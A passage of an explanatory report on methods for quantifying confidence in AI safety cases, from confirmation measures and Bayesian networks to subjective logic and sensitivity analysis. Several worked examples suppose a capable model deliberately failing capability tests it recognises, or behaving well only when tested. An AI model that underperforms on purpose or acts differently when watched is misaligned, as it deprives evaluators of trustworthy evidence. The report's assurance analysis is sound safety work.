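### Measuring how much evidence confirms a claim

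To say how much a result supports a claim, an assessor can use a confirmation measure. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several, including one from the economist John Maynard Keynes and one that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed for wartime codebreaking. With *C* for the useful claim, *E* for the evidence and ¬*C* for "*C* is false", they are

Keynes = log [*P*(*C* | *E*) / *P*(*C*)]

Good = log [*P*(*E* | *C*) / *P*(*E* | ¬*C*)].

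Keynes's measure compares confidence in the claim after the evidence, called the posterior, with confidence before it, called the prior. Good's measure compares how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. This ratio is called the likelihood ratio, and it also equals the odds after the evidence divided by the odds before it. (A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1.) Both measures are zero for irrelevant evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. In base 10, they give:

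| Confidence before | Confidence after | Keynes | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 1.04 |

The top two rows both end at 90% confidence, but in the second row the assessor started at 85%, so the evidence added only five points. A developer who reports only the final figure hides this difference. The prior may be well supported, but the developer then has to present that support rather than attribute all of the confidence to the tests.

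Bloomfield and Rushby call a score of 0.26 on Keynes's measure "rather lukewarm". That seems harsh, because even certainty would score only 0.30 when the starting probability is 0.5. Evidence that raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 scores higher on Keynes's measure than evidence that raises it from 0.9 to 0.99. On Good's measure, the second scores slightly higher, as it cuts the chance of being wrong to a tenth.

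Evidence for a claim can also score highly and still leave the claim improbable. Learning that a playing card is an ace raises the chance that it is the ace of hearts from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. This scores 1.11 on Keynes's measure, yet the card is probably another ace. The ace of hearts is red, but learning that the card is an ace doesn't make it any more likely to be red. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that when a claim combines several statements, each needs its own support. A developer who claims that a model can neither write phishing emails nor find software flaws can't rely on phishing tests alone.

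Good's measure is more useful for an inability argument because it requires the assessor to estimate how likely a capable model would be to fail the tests. Suppose a model without the ability fails them 95% of the time and a capable one fails by bad luck 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 9.5, and failure raises confidence in inability from 50% to 90%. Suppose also that a capable model has a 30% chance of recognising the tests and failing on purpose. Its probability of failing is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37%, so the ratio drops to 2.6 and confidence rises only to 72%. If a capable model would always withhold its ability, failing the tests would be no evidence of inability.

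More tests of the same kind add little, since a model that withheld its ability once would probably do so again. With these figures, a second failure raises confidence only from 72% to 75%. If the testers instead train the model on hacking tasks, which would expose a withholding model 80% of the time, and it still fails, confidence rises to 93%. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise advise looking for diverse evidence, meaning a result that would be surprising if the claim were false, even to someone who already knew the first result.

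Assurance 2.0 does not specify how high a measure has to be for an assessor to accept a premise. Barrett and colleagues suggest that this is because the right threshold depends on the system and on how much harm it could do. Two assessors could therefore calculate the same score and disagree about whether to accept the premise. An assessor should at least set the threshold before seeing the results.

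### A Bayesian network for testing

The likelihoods are harder to estimate when several things can go wrong together. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows showing which depend on which, and software can use it to update all the probabilities when one changes. Bloomfield and Rushby build one for the claim that a program is correct because it passed its tests. Their network includes the test oracle, the person or program that decides whether each result is a pass.

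They assume a 99% chance that the program's specification is correct. The other quantities depend on this:

| Statement | Chance if the specification is correct | Chance if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The system is correct | 99% | 50% |
| The specification is easy to test against | 95% | 20% |
| The oracle is reliable, if the specification is easy to test against | 99% | 2% |
| The oracle is reliable, if it is not | 70% | 1% |

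With a reliable oracle, a correct system always passes and an incorrect system passes 5% of the time. With an unreliable oracle, a correct system passes half the time.

The oracle is unreliable in about 3% of all cases but in 35% of those where the system is incorrect, because a wrong specification tends to produce both a faulty system and a faulty oracle. An incorrect system passes the tests 33% of the time and a correct one 98.5% of the time, so a pass favors correctness by a likelihood ratio of about 3.

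Bloomfield and Rushby then require the developer to check, before testing, that the specification is easy to test against. With this check, the oracle is unreliable in only 10% of the cases where the system is incorrect. An incorrect system passes 13% of the time, a correct one passes 99.45% of the time, and the ratio rises to about 7.5. On Good's measure, the weight of the evidence rises from 0.47 to 0.87, although the tests are the same.

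This improvement is hard to see from the posterior alone because the prior was already high. Confidence that a system is correct was 98.5% before any testing, and passing the tests raises it to 99.5% without the check and 99.85% with it. An assessor who started at 50% would reach only 75% without the check and 88% with it.

Bloomfield and Rushby say their inputs were "plucked from the air" and that the relationships matter more than the values. One input seems to be misprinted. They give 30% as the chance that an unreliable oracle passes an incorrect system, but their results require about 86%. With 30%, an incorrect system would pass 14% of the time before the check and 8% after it. The check would still help, but the likelihood ratios before and after it would be about 7 and 13 instead of 3 and 7.5.

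The same problem can affect tests of an AI model. A developer that misunderstands how attackers would use the model can both choose the wrong tasks and score the answers wrongly. An outside expert's review of the threat description could then strengthen the evidence more than another hundred tasks would.

### What testing without failures can predict

By one rule, a system that has run for *n* hours without a failure has about even odds of running another *n* hours without one. One way to derive this rule is to treat every failure rate as equally likely before the run. The chance of *m* more hours without a failure is then *n*/(*n* + *m*), which is 50% for another *n* hours and 9% for another 10*n*.

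Testing alone is impractical for systems with the strictest safety requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that a commercial aircraft needs a rate of catastrophic failure no worse than about one in a billion hours. Showing this by testing would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Even testing 1,000 copies at once would take more than a century.

Conservative Bayesian inference gets further by using what the assessor already believes. It extends the formula for possibly perfect software, with *P* as the confidence before testing that the system has no critical faults and *f* as the hourly chance of failure if it has some. After *n* hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *m* is

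[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*+*m*</sup>] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>].

The top line is the chance of surviving all *n* + *m* hours, and the bottom line is the chance of surviving the first *n*. Nobody knows *f*, so the assessor uses whichever value gives the lowest answer, which is what makes the method conservative. The results are minimum chances:

| What the assessor believes before testing | Another *n* hours without failure | Another 10*n* hours |
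|---|---|---|
| 95% confident of no critical faults | 99% | 96% |
| 50% confident of no critical faults | 83% | 60% |

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore say that an assessor with 95% prior confidence can expect another 10*n* hours without a critical failure. Regulators can also begin with enough assurance for the first few aircraft and months, then use experience from service to build assurance for an aircraft's whole working life. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10,000 hours of testing might then be enough.

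Most of this assurance comes from the prior. An assessor who is 95% confident that a system has no critical faults already gives it at least a 95% probability of running indefinitely. Testing it for *n* hours raises the minimum probability that it will run for the next 10*n* hours by little more than one percentage point. The prior is therefore a premise that needs its own evidence, which is scarce for a large language model. The calculation also assumes that the test hours are representative of the hours that follow, which may not be true of a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

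### Getting the probabilities from people and models

Someone has to supply the probabilities used in all these calculations. Barrett and colleagues note that this is sometimes easy. If the claim is only that a model scored below a certain threshold in a test, it follows from the recorded score, so its probability given the evidence is 1. The hard cases require a forecast, such as whether executives would take a profitable system offline within a day of learning that it was unsafe.

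Bloomfield and Rushby suggest letting experts give probabilities in words, with "very confident" standing for 0.99, "confident" for 0.9, "neutral" for 0.5 and "surprised" for 0.1. An assessor can also check whether an expert's answers are consistent, because Keynes's measure has the same value whether it is calculated from *P*(*C* | *E*)/*P*(*C*) or *P*(*E* | *C*)/*P*(*E*). Suppose an expert moves from neutral to confident that a model lacks an ability after seeing it fail its tests, a ratio of 1.8. If the expert also puts the chance of failure at 90% for a model without the ability and 80% overall, the second ratio is only about 1.1, so at least one of the four answers has to change.

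Barrett and colleagues propose using language models as the experts. The panel would be the same one they used to estimate how likely the defeaters were, made up of GPT-4o-mini instances. It follows a version of the Delphi method for combining expert forecasts. Each instance played one of 40 roles, such as economist or futurist. The rounds stopped early if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to instances whose answers had varied least between rounds.

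The 100 Metaculus questions in the trial all appeared after 1 December 2023. The model's training data ended that October, so it could not have learned the answers. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning that events it called 70% likely, for example, came closer to happening 70% of the time. This was true even though some of those forecasters could use more than six months of later news.

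However, forecasts can be well calibrated and still useless. If 40% of the questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which questions are more likely to turn out "yes". The panel also gave fewer extreme probabilities than Metaculus. Safety cases often depend on the difference between 95% and 99.9%, and 100 questions are too few to test a method in that range. Another weakness is that the weighting gives more influence to an instance that repeats the same wrong answer in every round.

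The panel tended to disagree more on questions it got wrong, though this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). Many of its largest differences from Metaculus were on fast-changing political and organisational questions, where the model lacked recent information. Whether executives would follow a shutdown plan is a question of this kind. Barrett and colleagues suggest giving the panel the evidence from the safety case and adding human experts, who would know more about the company and its current situation.

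## Combining confidence in the premises into confidence in the conclusion

An assessor who has a probability for every premise still needs one for the top claim. Several rules can combine the premise probabilities, and their results for the same three premises range from 55% to 99.7%. The right rule depends on whether the claim requires all of the premises, any one of them is enough, or each covers a different situation.

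### Adams's theorem

In the 1960s the philosopher Ernest Adams worked out how doubt passes from premises to conclusion in a deductive argument. If the argument is valid, the doubt about its conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about its premises:

doubt(*C*) ≤ doubt(*A*<sub>1</sub>) + … + doubt(*A*<sub>*n*</sub>).

The proof is short:

1. Because the argument is valid, at least one premise is false whenever *C* is false.
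2. The chance that *C* is false is therefore no greater than the chance that at least one premise is false.
3. That chance is no greater than the sum of the premises' separate chances of being false. The sum may be too high, because it counts a situation twice if two premises are false in it.

*The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington, 1995) illustrates the theorem with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, laid lengthwise in the box. Their lengths add up to 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. Similarly, if an assessor is 90% confident in C2.1 (no uplift for conventional attacks) and 80% confident in C2.2 (no risk of novel attacks), the probability that both are true is at least 70%. If the side-claim is certain, confidence in C1.1, the top claim for cyber risk, must also be at least 70%.

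The guarantee holds only if the argument is valid. Suppose someone is 90% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80% sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue. They must then be at least 70% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. Edgington points out that if the three are playing tennis instead, the same confidence in Mary beating John and John beating Sue puts no limit on the chance that Mary beats Sue, because Sue may beat Mary even if both other predictions come true. Likewise, if a safety case is missing a side-claim, high confidence in its stated premises guarantees nothing about the conclusion.

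Even in a valid argument, many small doubts about the premises can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, "this ticket will lose" is almost certain for each ticket, but "every ticket will lose" is false. The doubt about a valid argument's conclusion can be no greater than the sum of the doubts about its premises. Adams and Levine proved in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975) that this limit can't be improved without further information if every premise is essential to the argument. If an argument has 20 essential premises and 5% doubt about each, the doubts add up to 100%, so the argument doesn't guarantee its conclusion any probability above zero.

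Authors can reduce the problem by drawing conclusions that don't depend on every premise. In Adams and Levine's example, pollsters telephone 1,000 people, and 629 say they are Democrats. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats depends on every answer being right, but at least 600 are Democrats even if up to 29 of the 629 answers are wrong.

A developer can leave a similar margin in a claim about test results. Suppose testers record that a model solved 3 of 40 hacking tasks, and each result has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that "the model solved exactly 3" is false could be as high as 40%. "The model solved fewer than 8" is false only if at least 5 of the 37 recorded failures were really successes. The expected number of such errors is 0.37, so the chance of 5 or more is at most 0.37/5, or 7.4%, even if the errors tend to occur together.

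### When the claim needs every premise

The first rule, the sum of doubts, comes from Adams's theorem. Confidence in the conclusion is at least 1 minus the total doubt in the premises, or at least zero if that total exceeds 1. This holds however the premises are related. The doubts add up exactly when no two premises can be false together. Barrett and colleagues give independence as the condition, which is incorrect because independent premises are sometimes false together, so their doubts overlap.

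For independent premises, the assessor can multiply the confidences. This follows from the chain rule of probability,

*P*(*A* and *B*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* | *A*),

because independence means that *P*(*B* | *A*) is the same as *P*(*B*). With confidences of 90% and 80%, the product is 72%, slightly above the guaranteed 70%. If the premises are not independent, the assessor can keep the conditional probabilities and multiply those, so that the third factor is the chance of the third premise given the first two. This is the conditional chain.

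Barrett and colleagues tried the sum of doubts and the product on their claim that the developer would take at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and shut the system down. It has seven inputs: the strength of the evidence for each of three subclaims, a side-claim for each piece of evidence, and an overall side-claim that the three activities follow one another without delay. They made up the values for illustration:

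| Subclaim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Staff update the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| The system goes offline within one more day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

Multiplying 48%, 81% and 56% gives 22% confidence, and including the overall side-claim (80%) lowers this to 17%. The sum-of-doubts method gives 0% confidence, with or without the side-claim.

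Barrett and colleagues also worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence in the conclusion. If all seven inputs are equally strong, each has to reach about 99.3% under either rule. With 100 inputs, each would have to reach about 99.95%. They doubt that anyone could justify even 99.3% for a forecast about how an organisation will behave, and the seven-input argument is only a small part of a safety case.

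Bloomfield and Rushby have since re-examined the example and observe that its subclaims form a conditional chain. The second is about what happens once monitoring has detected an attack, and the third is about what happens after the update. The estimates are therefore already conditional, so multiplying them is exactly right whether or not the subclaims are independent. The assessors must estimate each one assuming that the earlier steps succeeded.

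The 22% is the chance that all three activities finish on time, which is different from the chance that the system is safe. A shutdown on the eighth day might still prevent any serious harm, and there may be no novel attack. A low figure can mean that the claim is stricter than safety requires.

### When one line of argument is enough

Sometimes several arguments support one claim, and each would be enough on its own. The claim then loses its support only if they all fail. If they fail independently, the assessor can multiply the doubts about each argument. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the claim is that a program has no unreachable code, meaning code that should never run. Testing supports this with 95% confidence, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, supports it with 90%. The remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%, so confidence in the claim is 99.5%.

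This rule is very sensitive to the assumption of independence. With two lines of argument at 49% each, multiplying the doubts gives 74% confidence in the conclusion. The true figure could be as low as 49%, if the second line succeeds only when the first does, or as high as 98%, if they never succeed together. For an assessor who knows nothing about the overlap, the safe rule is to use the confidence in the stronger line alone.

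Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the result by their confidence in a side-claim that the lines are diverse enough. With 90% confidence in that side-claim, the 99.5% falls to about 89.6%, which is less than testing gives alone. This is too low, because the testing still supports the claim with 95% confidence even if the two lines share all their weaknesses. A fairer figure is 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

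The product of doubts can also count the same confidence twice. Suppose an assessor was 90% sure of the claim before seeing any evidence. Testing alone would raise this to 95%, and static analysis alone would leave it at 90%. The static analysis adds nothing, but the rule still gives 99.5% for the two together. To avoid this, the assessor should use the chance that all the premises of a line are true, rather than overall confidence in the claim after seeing the evidence.

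### When exactly one scenario will occur

The last rule is for a claim that an author has split by situation. If exactly one of several scenarios will occur, confidence in the claim is a weighted average,

*P*(*C*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*n*</sub>*c*<sub>*n*</sub>,

where *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the chance of scenario *i* and *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is confidence in the claim if that scenario occurs. This is the law of total probability. With equal weights it becomes the ordinary average.

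In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby compared all these rules on a claim with three subclaims, at confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| Rule | When it applies | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All subclaims needed, relationship unknown | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 (minimum) |
| Product | All needed, independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
| Conditional chain | All needed, each depends on those before it | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
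| Average | One of three equally likely scenarios | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8)/3 | 0.85 |
| Weighted average | One of three scenarios with chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.865 |
| Maximum | Any one is enough, overlap unknown | Largest of the three | 0.9 (minimum) |
| Product of doubts | Any one is enough, independent | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 |

The 0.89 and 0.95 in the conditional chain are assumed conditional probabilities. The weighted average corrects an error in Bloomfield and Rushby, who give the result of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.85 as 0.865 when it is 0.86. They seem to have swapped the last two confidences.

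Adding the doubts leaves 45% doubt in the claim, 150 times as much as multiplying them does. A developer free to choose among the rules could therefore reach almost any conclusion. The author of a safety case should state how the subclaims support the claim before anyone does the arithmetic.

### Why Bloomfield and Rushby changed their method

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the sum-of-doubts and product rules for every step, but now consider them too conservative for general use. Confidence falls at each level of the argument, so a large case always ends with a low figure. The structure of the argument also makes little difference, since seven doubts have the same sum however the author groups them. Barrett and colleagues add that these rules penalise thorough authors, because every extra claim with any doubt lowers the result. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by hand,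 but this makes the assessment harder to reproduce.

Bloomfield and Rushby's best reason for moving away from the older rules is that safety case writers use multiple subclaims for different purposes. Logic requires every subclaim to be true, whatever its purpose, but two independent checks of one fact should raise confidence, while two separate requirements should lower it. Their complaint that the older rules produce low figures is weaker. If a claim really does need 100 uncertain premises to be true, a more generous formula doesn't remove the accumulated doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby still suggest using the older rules as warning signs, because the results are sensitive to weak subclaims and to large numbers of subclaims.

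### Testing the weighted average

Bloomfield and Rushby now suggest using the weighted average when an author splits a claim by hazard, component or operating condition. Whether the average is right depends on the claim. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a model gives no uplift for phishing, 85% for attacks on websites and 80% for ransomware. There is a 50% chance that the next attacker to use the model will try phishing, a 30% chance of an attack on a website and a 20% chance of ransomware.

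The weighted average of 86.5% is the correct confidence for the claim "the next attacker will get no uplift", because that attacker will use exactly one of the methods. The claim "the model gives no uplift for any of these methods" needs all three subclaims to be true, and confidence in it is between 55% and 80%. It can't exceed 80%, the confidence in the weakest subclaim, because whenever all three are true, that one is true as well. The weighted average is therefore too high for this claim by at least 6.5 percentage points. The second claim is the one that matters for deployment, because a model with millions of users will face all three kinds of attack.

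Bloomfield and Rushby partly anticipate this problem. In their example with two hazards, they use three scenarios: the first hazard alone, the second alone, and everything else, including both together. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10% and confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%, they get an overall confidence of 90.5%, or 89.6% after allowing for 99% confidence in the side-claim. This calculation is reasonable for one short flight, when only one scenario will occur. Over years of service all of them may occur, and the chance that the system handles every one is at most 80%.

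The average is meant to represent the share of concerns about a claim that its subclaims eliminate. But a claim can be false because of a single remaining concern, so the share eliminated is not the chance that the claim is true. An average can also hide one very weak subclaim among many strong ones, as Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway have shown with counterexamples to several methods.

### Bayesian networks

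When premises depend on each other in more complicated ways, an assessor can describe the dependencies in a Bayesian network, like the one for software testing. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a developer keeps its security team fully staffed. Detection and shutdown each have a 95% chance of success with a full team and a 50% chance without one. Once staffing is known, the two are independent.

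Detection and shutdown each then succeed 86% of the time overall, and multiplying these figures gives 74%. The network gives 0.8 × 0.95² + 0.2 × 0.5², or about 77%, which is higher because detection and shutdown tend to succeed or fail together. This correlation raises the probability of a claim that needs both, but would lower the probability of a claim supported by two alternative lines of argument.

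Bayesian networks can require a lot of information. A claim that depends on ten others, each true or false, can need 1,024 probabilities. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli tried to generate the network automatically from the safety argument. Bloomfield and Rushby object that the argument doesn't include facts such as two activities relying on the same team, so a person has to add them. They recommend using simple rules for most steps and networks for those with complex dependencies.

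### Dempster–Shafer theory

An assessor may give a claim a probability of 50% because the evidence on each side is equally strong, or because there is no evidence. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a theory that distinguishes these cases. In their theory, the assessor divides a total belief mass of 1 among the possible answers, and may assign some of it to a group of answers without choosing between them.

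For example, an expert might assign 0.7 to "the model lacks this ability", 0.1 to "the model has it" and 0.2 to "one or the other". The claim that the model lacks the ability then has a belief of 0.7 and a plausibility of 0.9, which is 1 minus the 0.1 assigned against it. The difference of 0.2 is the amount the expert has left undecided.

Dempster's rule combines two independent sources by multiplying their masses, discarding the contradictory combinations, and scaling up the rest to total 1. An example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh shows how this can go wrong. Suppose one investigator of an incident assigns 0.99 to cause A and 0.01 to cause C, while another assigns 0.99 to cause B and 0.01 to cause C. The only consistent combination is C with C, so the rule makes C certain, although both investigators thought it very unlikely.

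The investigators caused much of this trouble by completely ruling out each other's favourite. If each moves 0.01 from their favourite to "undecided", Dempster's rule gives A and B 0.49 each and C only 0.015. But the rule should be used carefully, because such a small change reverses its answer. Researchers have proposed many replacements without settling on one.

Bloomfield and Rushby reject using the theory in Assurance 2.0 for a different reason. They think it uses one calculation to assess whether the argument is sound, whether it survives objections and how strong it is. They prefer to settle soundness and objections before calculating confidence.

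### Subjective logic

Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, also keeps ignorance separate from disbelief. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses it to carry confidence through a whole argument. Each claim gets an opinion made up of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. A fourth number, the base rate, is the probability the assessor would give the claim without evidence, often 0.5.

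Test results can supply an opinion. With *r* successes and *s* failures,

*b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *u* = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

If monitoring detects 18 of 20 simulated attacks, belief is 0.82, and disbelief and uncertainty are each 0.09. If it detects 180 of 200, belief is 0.89, disbelief is 0.10 and uncertainty falls to 0.01. These opinions are about whether monitoring will detect a typical attack. An assessor can't use them for the claim that it detects every attack, because a single miss refutes that claim.

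In their worked example, Herd and colleagues have a top claim that needs two subclaims, with opinions (0.82, 0, 0.18) and (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The formula for combining them appears in *Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits* (2021). With base rates of 0.5 it simplifies to

*b* = *b*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub> + (*b*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub> + *u*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub>)/3

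*d* = *d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub>

*u* = 1 − *b* − *d*.

Belief that both subclaims hold is 0.82 × 0.85 + (0.82 × 0.10 + 0.18 × 0.85)/3, or 0.775. Disbelief is 0.05, and the remaining 0.175 is uncertainty. For the last step, from the two subclaims to the top claim, Herd and colleagues assign the inference a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. Belief in the top claim is therefore 0.74, and uncertainty rises to 0.21.

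An opinion converts to an ordinary probability equal to its belief plus its base rate times its uncertainty. This gives the two subclaims probabilities of 0.91 and 0.90. Their combination has a base rate of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and a probability of 0.775 + 0.25 × 0.175, or 0.819, which equals 0.91 × 0.90. When a claim needs every premise, subjective logic therefore gives the same probability as the product rule, but it also records how much of the doubt comes from missing evidence. Here, most of the doubt comes from missing evidence, so more testing might help.

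Herd and colleagues also tried two extreme cases. With perfect evidence, belief in the top claim reaches only 0.86, because each inference adds some uncertainty. With no evidence, the top claim has an uncertainty of 1. Under the product rule, an assessor who knew nothing about three premises and gave each 50% would instead get 12.5%, which could look like evidence against the claim.

The method has operators for other kinds of support, including alternative lines of argument and several sources of evidence for one claim. But Herd and colleagues acknowledge that its main operators require independent evidence, and that evidence in safety cases often isn't independent, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset. Assessors also have to supply an opinion about every inference, so larger arguments require more opinions.

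### Doing without numbers

Many safety practitioners distrust all such calculations. Barrett and colleagues cite an interview study of 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Some doubted that anyone could reduce varied evidence to a single number.

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) point out in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence* that a probability doesn't show how well founded it is, and that an assessor loses this information when combining probabilities. They would instead call a claim true or false only if the evidence points clearly one way, its interpretation is uncontroversial, and both its source and the methods behind it are trustworthy. Otherwise they would call the claim uncertain, unless the developer can control or check it well enough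 to treat it as an assumption.

Hafver and colleagues' rule, like the three-valued rule in Assurance 2.0, passes doubt about a side-claim to the parent claim. Unlike that rule, it also allows a false subclaim to make the parent false if the side-claim is true. They apply their rule to software that looks for cracks in photographs. The software found cracks as well as experts did when both used the same pictures, but experts might find more by inspecting the structure in person, so the claim that the software is as good as a physical inspection remains uncertain.

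They mention that their rule could become a formula. With *A* for the subclaims taken together and *B* for the side-claim, it would be

*P*(*C*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B*) + 0.5 × (1 − *P*(*B*)).

If *P*(*A*) is 90% and *P*(*B*) is 80%, the formula gives 82%, while multiplying the two gives 72%. The extra ten points come from assuming that the claim has an even chance of being true when the side-claim is false. Hafver and colleagues advise against using the formula because the result would look more precise than the knowledge behind it.

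Hafver and colleagues' warning is fair, but their alternative, which they have not yet tested on a real case, gives a decision-maker little help. A single uncertain premise can make the top claim uncertain, whether the doubt about that premise is 2% or 40%. Almost all safety cases for frontier AI would get this result, and the developer would still have to decide which doubts to reduce first.

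## Testing how far one false premise moves the conclusion

A developer can find which doubts matter most by changing one premise at a time and seeing how far the conclusion moves. Engineers call this sensitivity analysis. It works only for doubts that somebody has noticed. If a premise is false and nobody knows, every figure in the case stays the same, even though the case may not support its conclusion.

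### Known doubts and undiscovered falsehoods

Suppose a cyber safety case relies on the premise that the model had a web browser during its hacking tests, but a configuration error switched the browser off in every test and nobody has noticed.

Assessors who use the three-valued rule from Assurance 2.0 have accepted the false premise as true, so C1.1, the top claim for cyber risk, still counts as true. When a reviewer finds the error, they have to mark the premise as false, and every claim that depends on it, including C1.1, becomes unsupported. The status of C1.1 changes only when someone finds the error, although the case was just as weak before then.

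The hidden error doesn't change a calculated probability either. An assessor who is 99% confident in the premise will put 99% into the calculation whether or not the browser was working, because the figure describes what the assessor knows. But the remaining 1% does allow for an error of this kind. If the assessor is well calibrated, about one in a hundred premises held with this confidence will be false, though the calculation can't show which.

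An allowance for a false premise changes a decision only if it is large enough. Suppose a company releases a model only if confidence in the case is at least 95%, and its assessors are 97% confident in everything except the premise about the browser. An assessor who treats that premise as certain gets 97%, and one who gives it 99% gets 96%, so both approve the release. An assessor who knows that testers often make mistakes when setting up tools might give it 90%, which lowers the result to 87%. The company then holds the model back, although nobody has found the error.

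Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that people can rarely be certain that a claim about safety or reliability is true. If so, an assessor who assigns such a claim a probability of 100% is nearly always overconfident.

### One weak premise among seven

How far a known doubt should move the conclusion depends on how the premises support it. The table starts with seven premises at 99% each and then lowers one of them:

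| How the premises support the claim | Rule | All at 99% | One falls to 50% | One falls to 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All needed | Three-valued rule | True | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| All needed, relationship unknown | Sum of doubts | 93% | 44% | 0% |
| All needed, independent | Product | 93% | 47% | 0% |
| One of seven equally likely scenarios will occur | Average | 99% | 92% | 85% |
| Any one is enough, independent | Product of doubts | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

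(The top row assumes that assessors accept a premise at 99% but not at 50%.)

The large drop is right if the claim needs every premise. For example, the argument that a developer would detect a new type of attack and shut the system down within seven days has seven inputs and needs them all. Confidence in that claim can't exceed the 50% confidence in its weakest premise, so an average of 92% is far too high. The average is 85% even when one premise is certainly false.

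The average is right only if the claim is about a single event, such as "the next attacker will get no uplift", and that attacker is equally likely to use any of seven methods.

If any one premise is enough to support the claim and the premises fail independently, losing one hardly matters. Doubt about the claim rises fiftyfold, but only from 1 in 100 trillion to 1 in 2 trillion. No assessor should believe figures this small, because the chance that something undermines all seven lines of argument at once is bound to be much larger.

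Sensitivity analysis also shows where more work would help most. In the invented figures for the seven-day claim, confidence was 48% for detecting the attack, 81% for updating the safety case and 56% for taking the system offline, which multiply to 22%. Making detection certain would raise the result to 45%, compared with 39% for making the shutdown certain and 27% for the update. If the three improvements would take about the same effort, the developer should start with detection, the weakest premise.

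### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) tested whether published methods give sensible results when a premise is weak. They found 12 methods in 15 papers. Five use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related approaches, and one uses weighted averages. For each method, they looked for evidence that it works and tried to reproduce an example from its authors. They then changed the inputs to look for implausible results, keeping the authors' weights and formulas so that nobody could blame those results on misuse.

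They found implausible results for nine of the 12. Two of the other three had no published example that they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for the test.

One of the nine is a Bayesian network for the claim that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. Its inputs include the assessor's confidence that the hazard list is complete. The original value of 85% gave 89.5% confidence in safety. When Graydon and Holloway raised it to 99.9%, the result was 90.0%. When they lowered it to 0.1%, which represents an assessor who is almost certain that the engineers missed a hazard, the result was still 86.4%.

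The cause is a single assumption. The three results fit the formula

confidence in safety = 0.9 × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *r*],

where 0.9 is the confidence that A and B are gone, *c* is the confidence that the list is complete, and *r* is the chance that the premises are adequate even if it is not. In this network *r* is 0.96, so the completeness of the list can hardly matter. With *r* at 0.5, the same cut in *c* would take confidence in safety from 90% to 45%. With *r* at 0, it would fall to 0.09%. The value of *r* is therefore a premise that needs its own support, but the original authors called the table behind it "very arbitrary".

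A method based on Dempster–Shafer theory has a different weakness, because it averages the evidence over all the hazards. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards and scored the evidence that engineers had dealt with each one at about 0.8 out of 1. They then cut the score for one hazard to 0.05, as if the evidence strongly suggested that engineers had not dealt with it. The score for the claim that engineers had dealt with every hazard fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, and the method still accepted the argument.

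A weak premise can have little effect on the conclusion even when there are only a few premises. Another method combined the evidence for four safety requirements. It assigned 99% of the belief to "very high" confidence in the system's safety when the evidence for all four was very strong, and still assigned 97% when the evidence for one was very weak.

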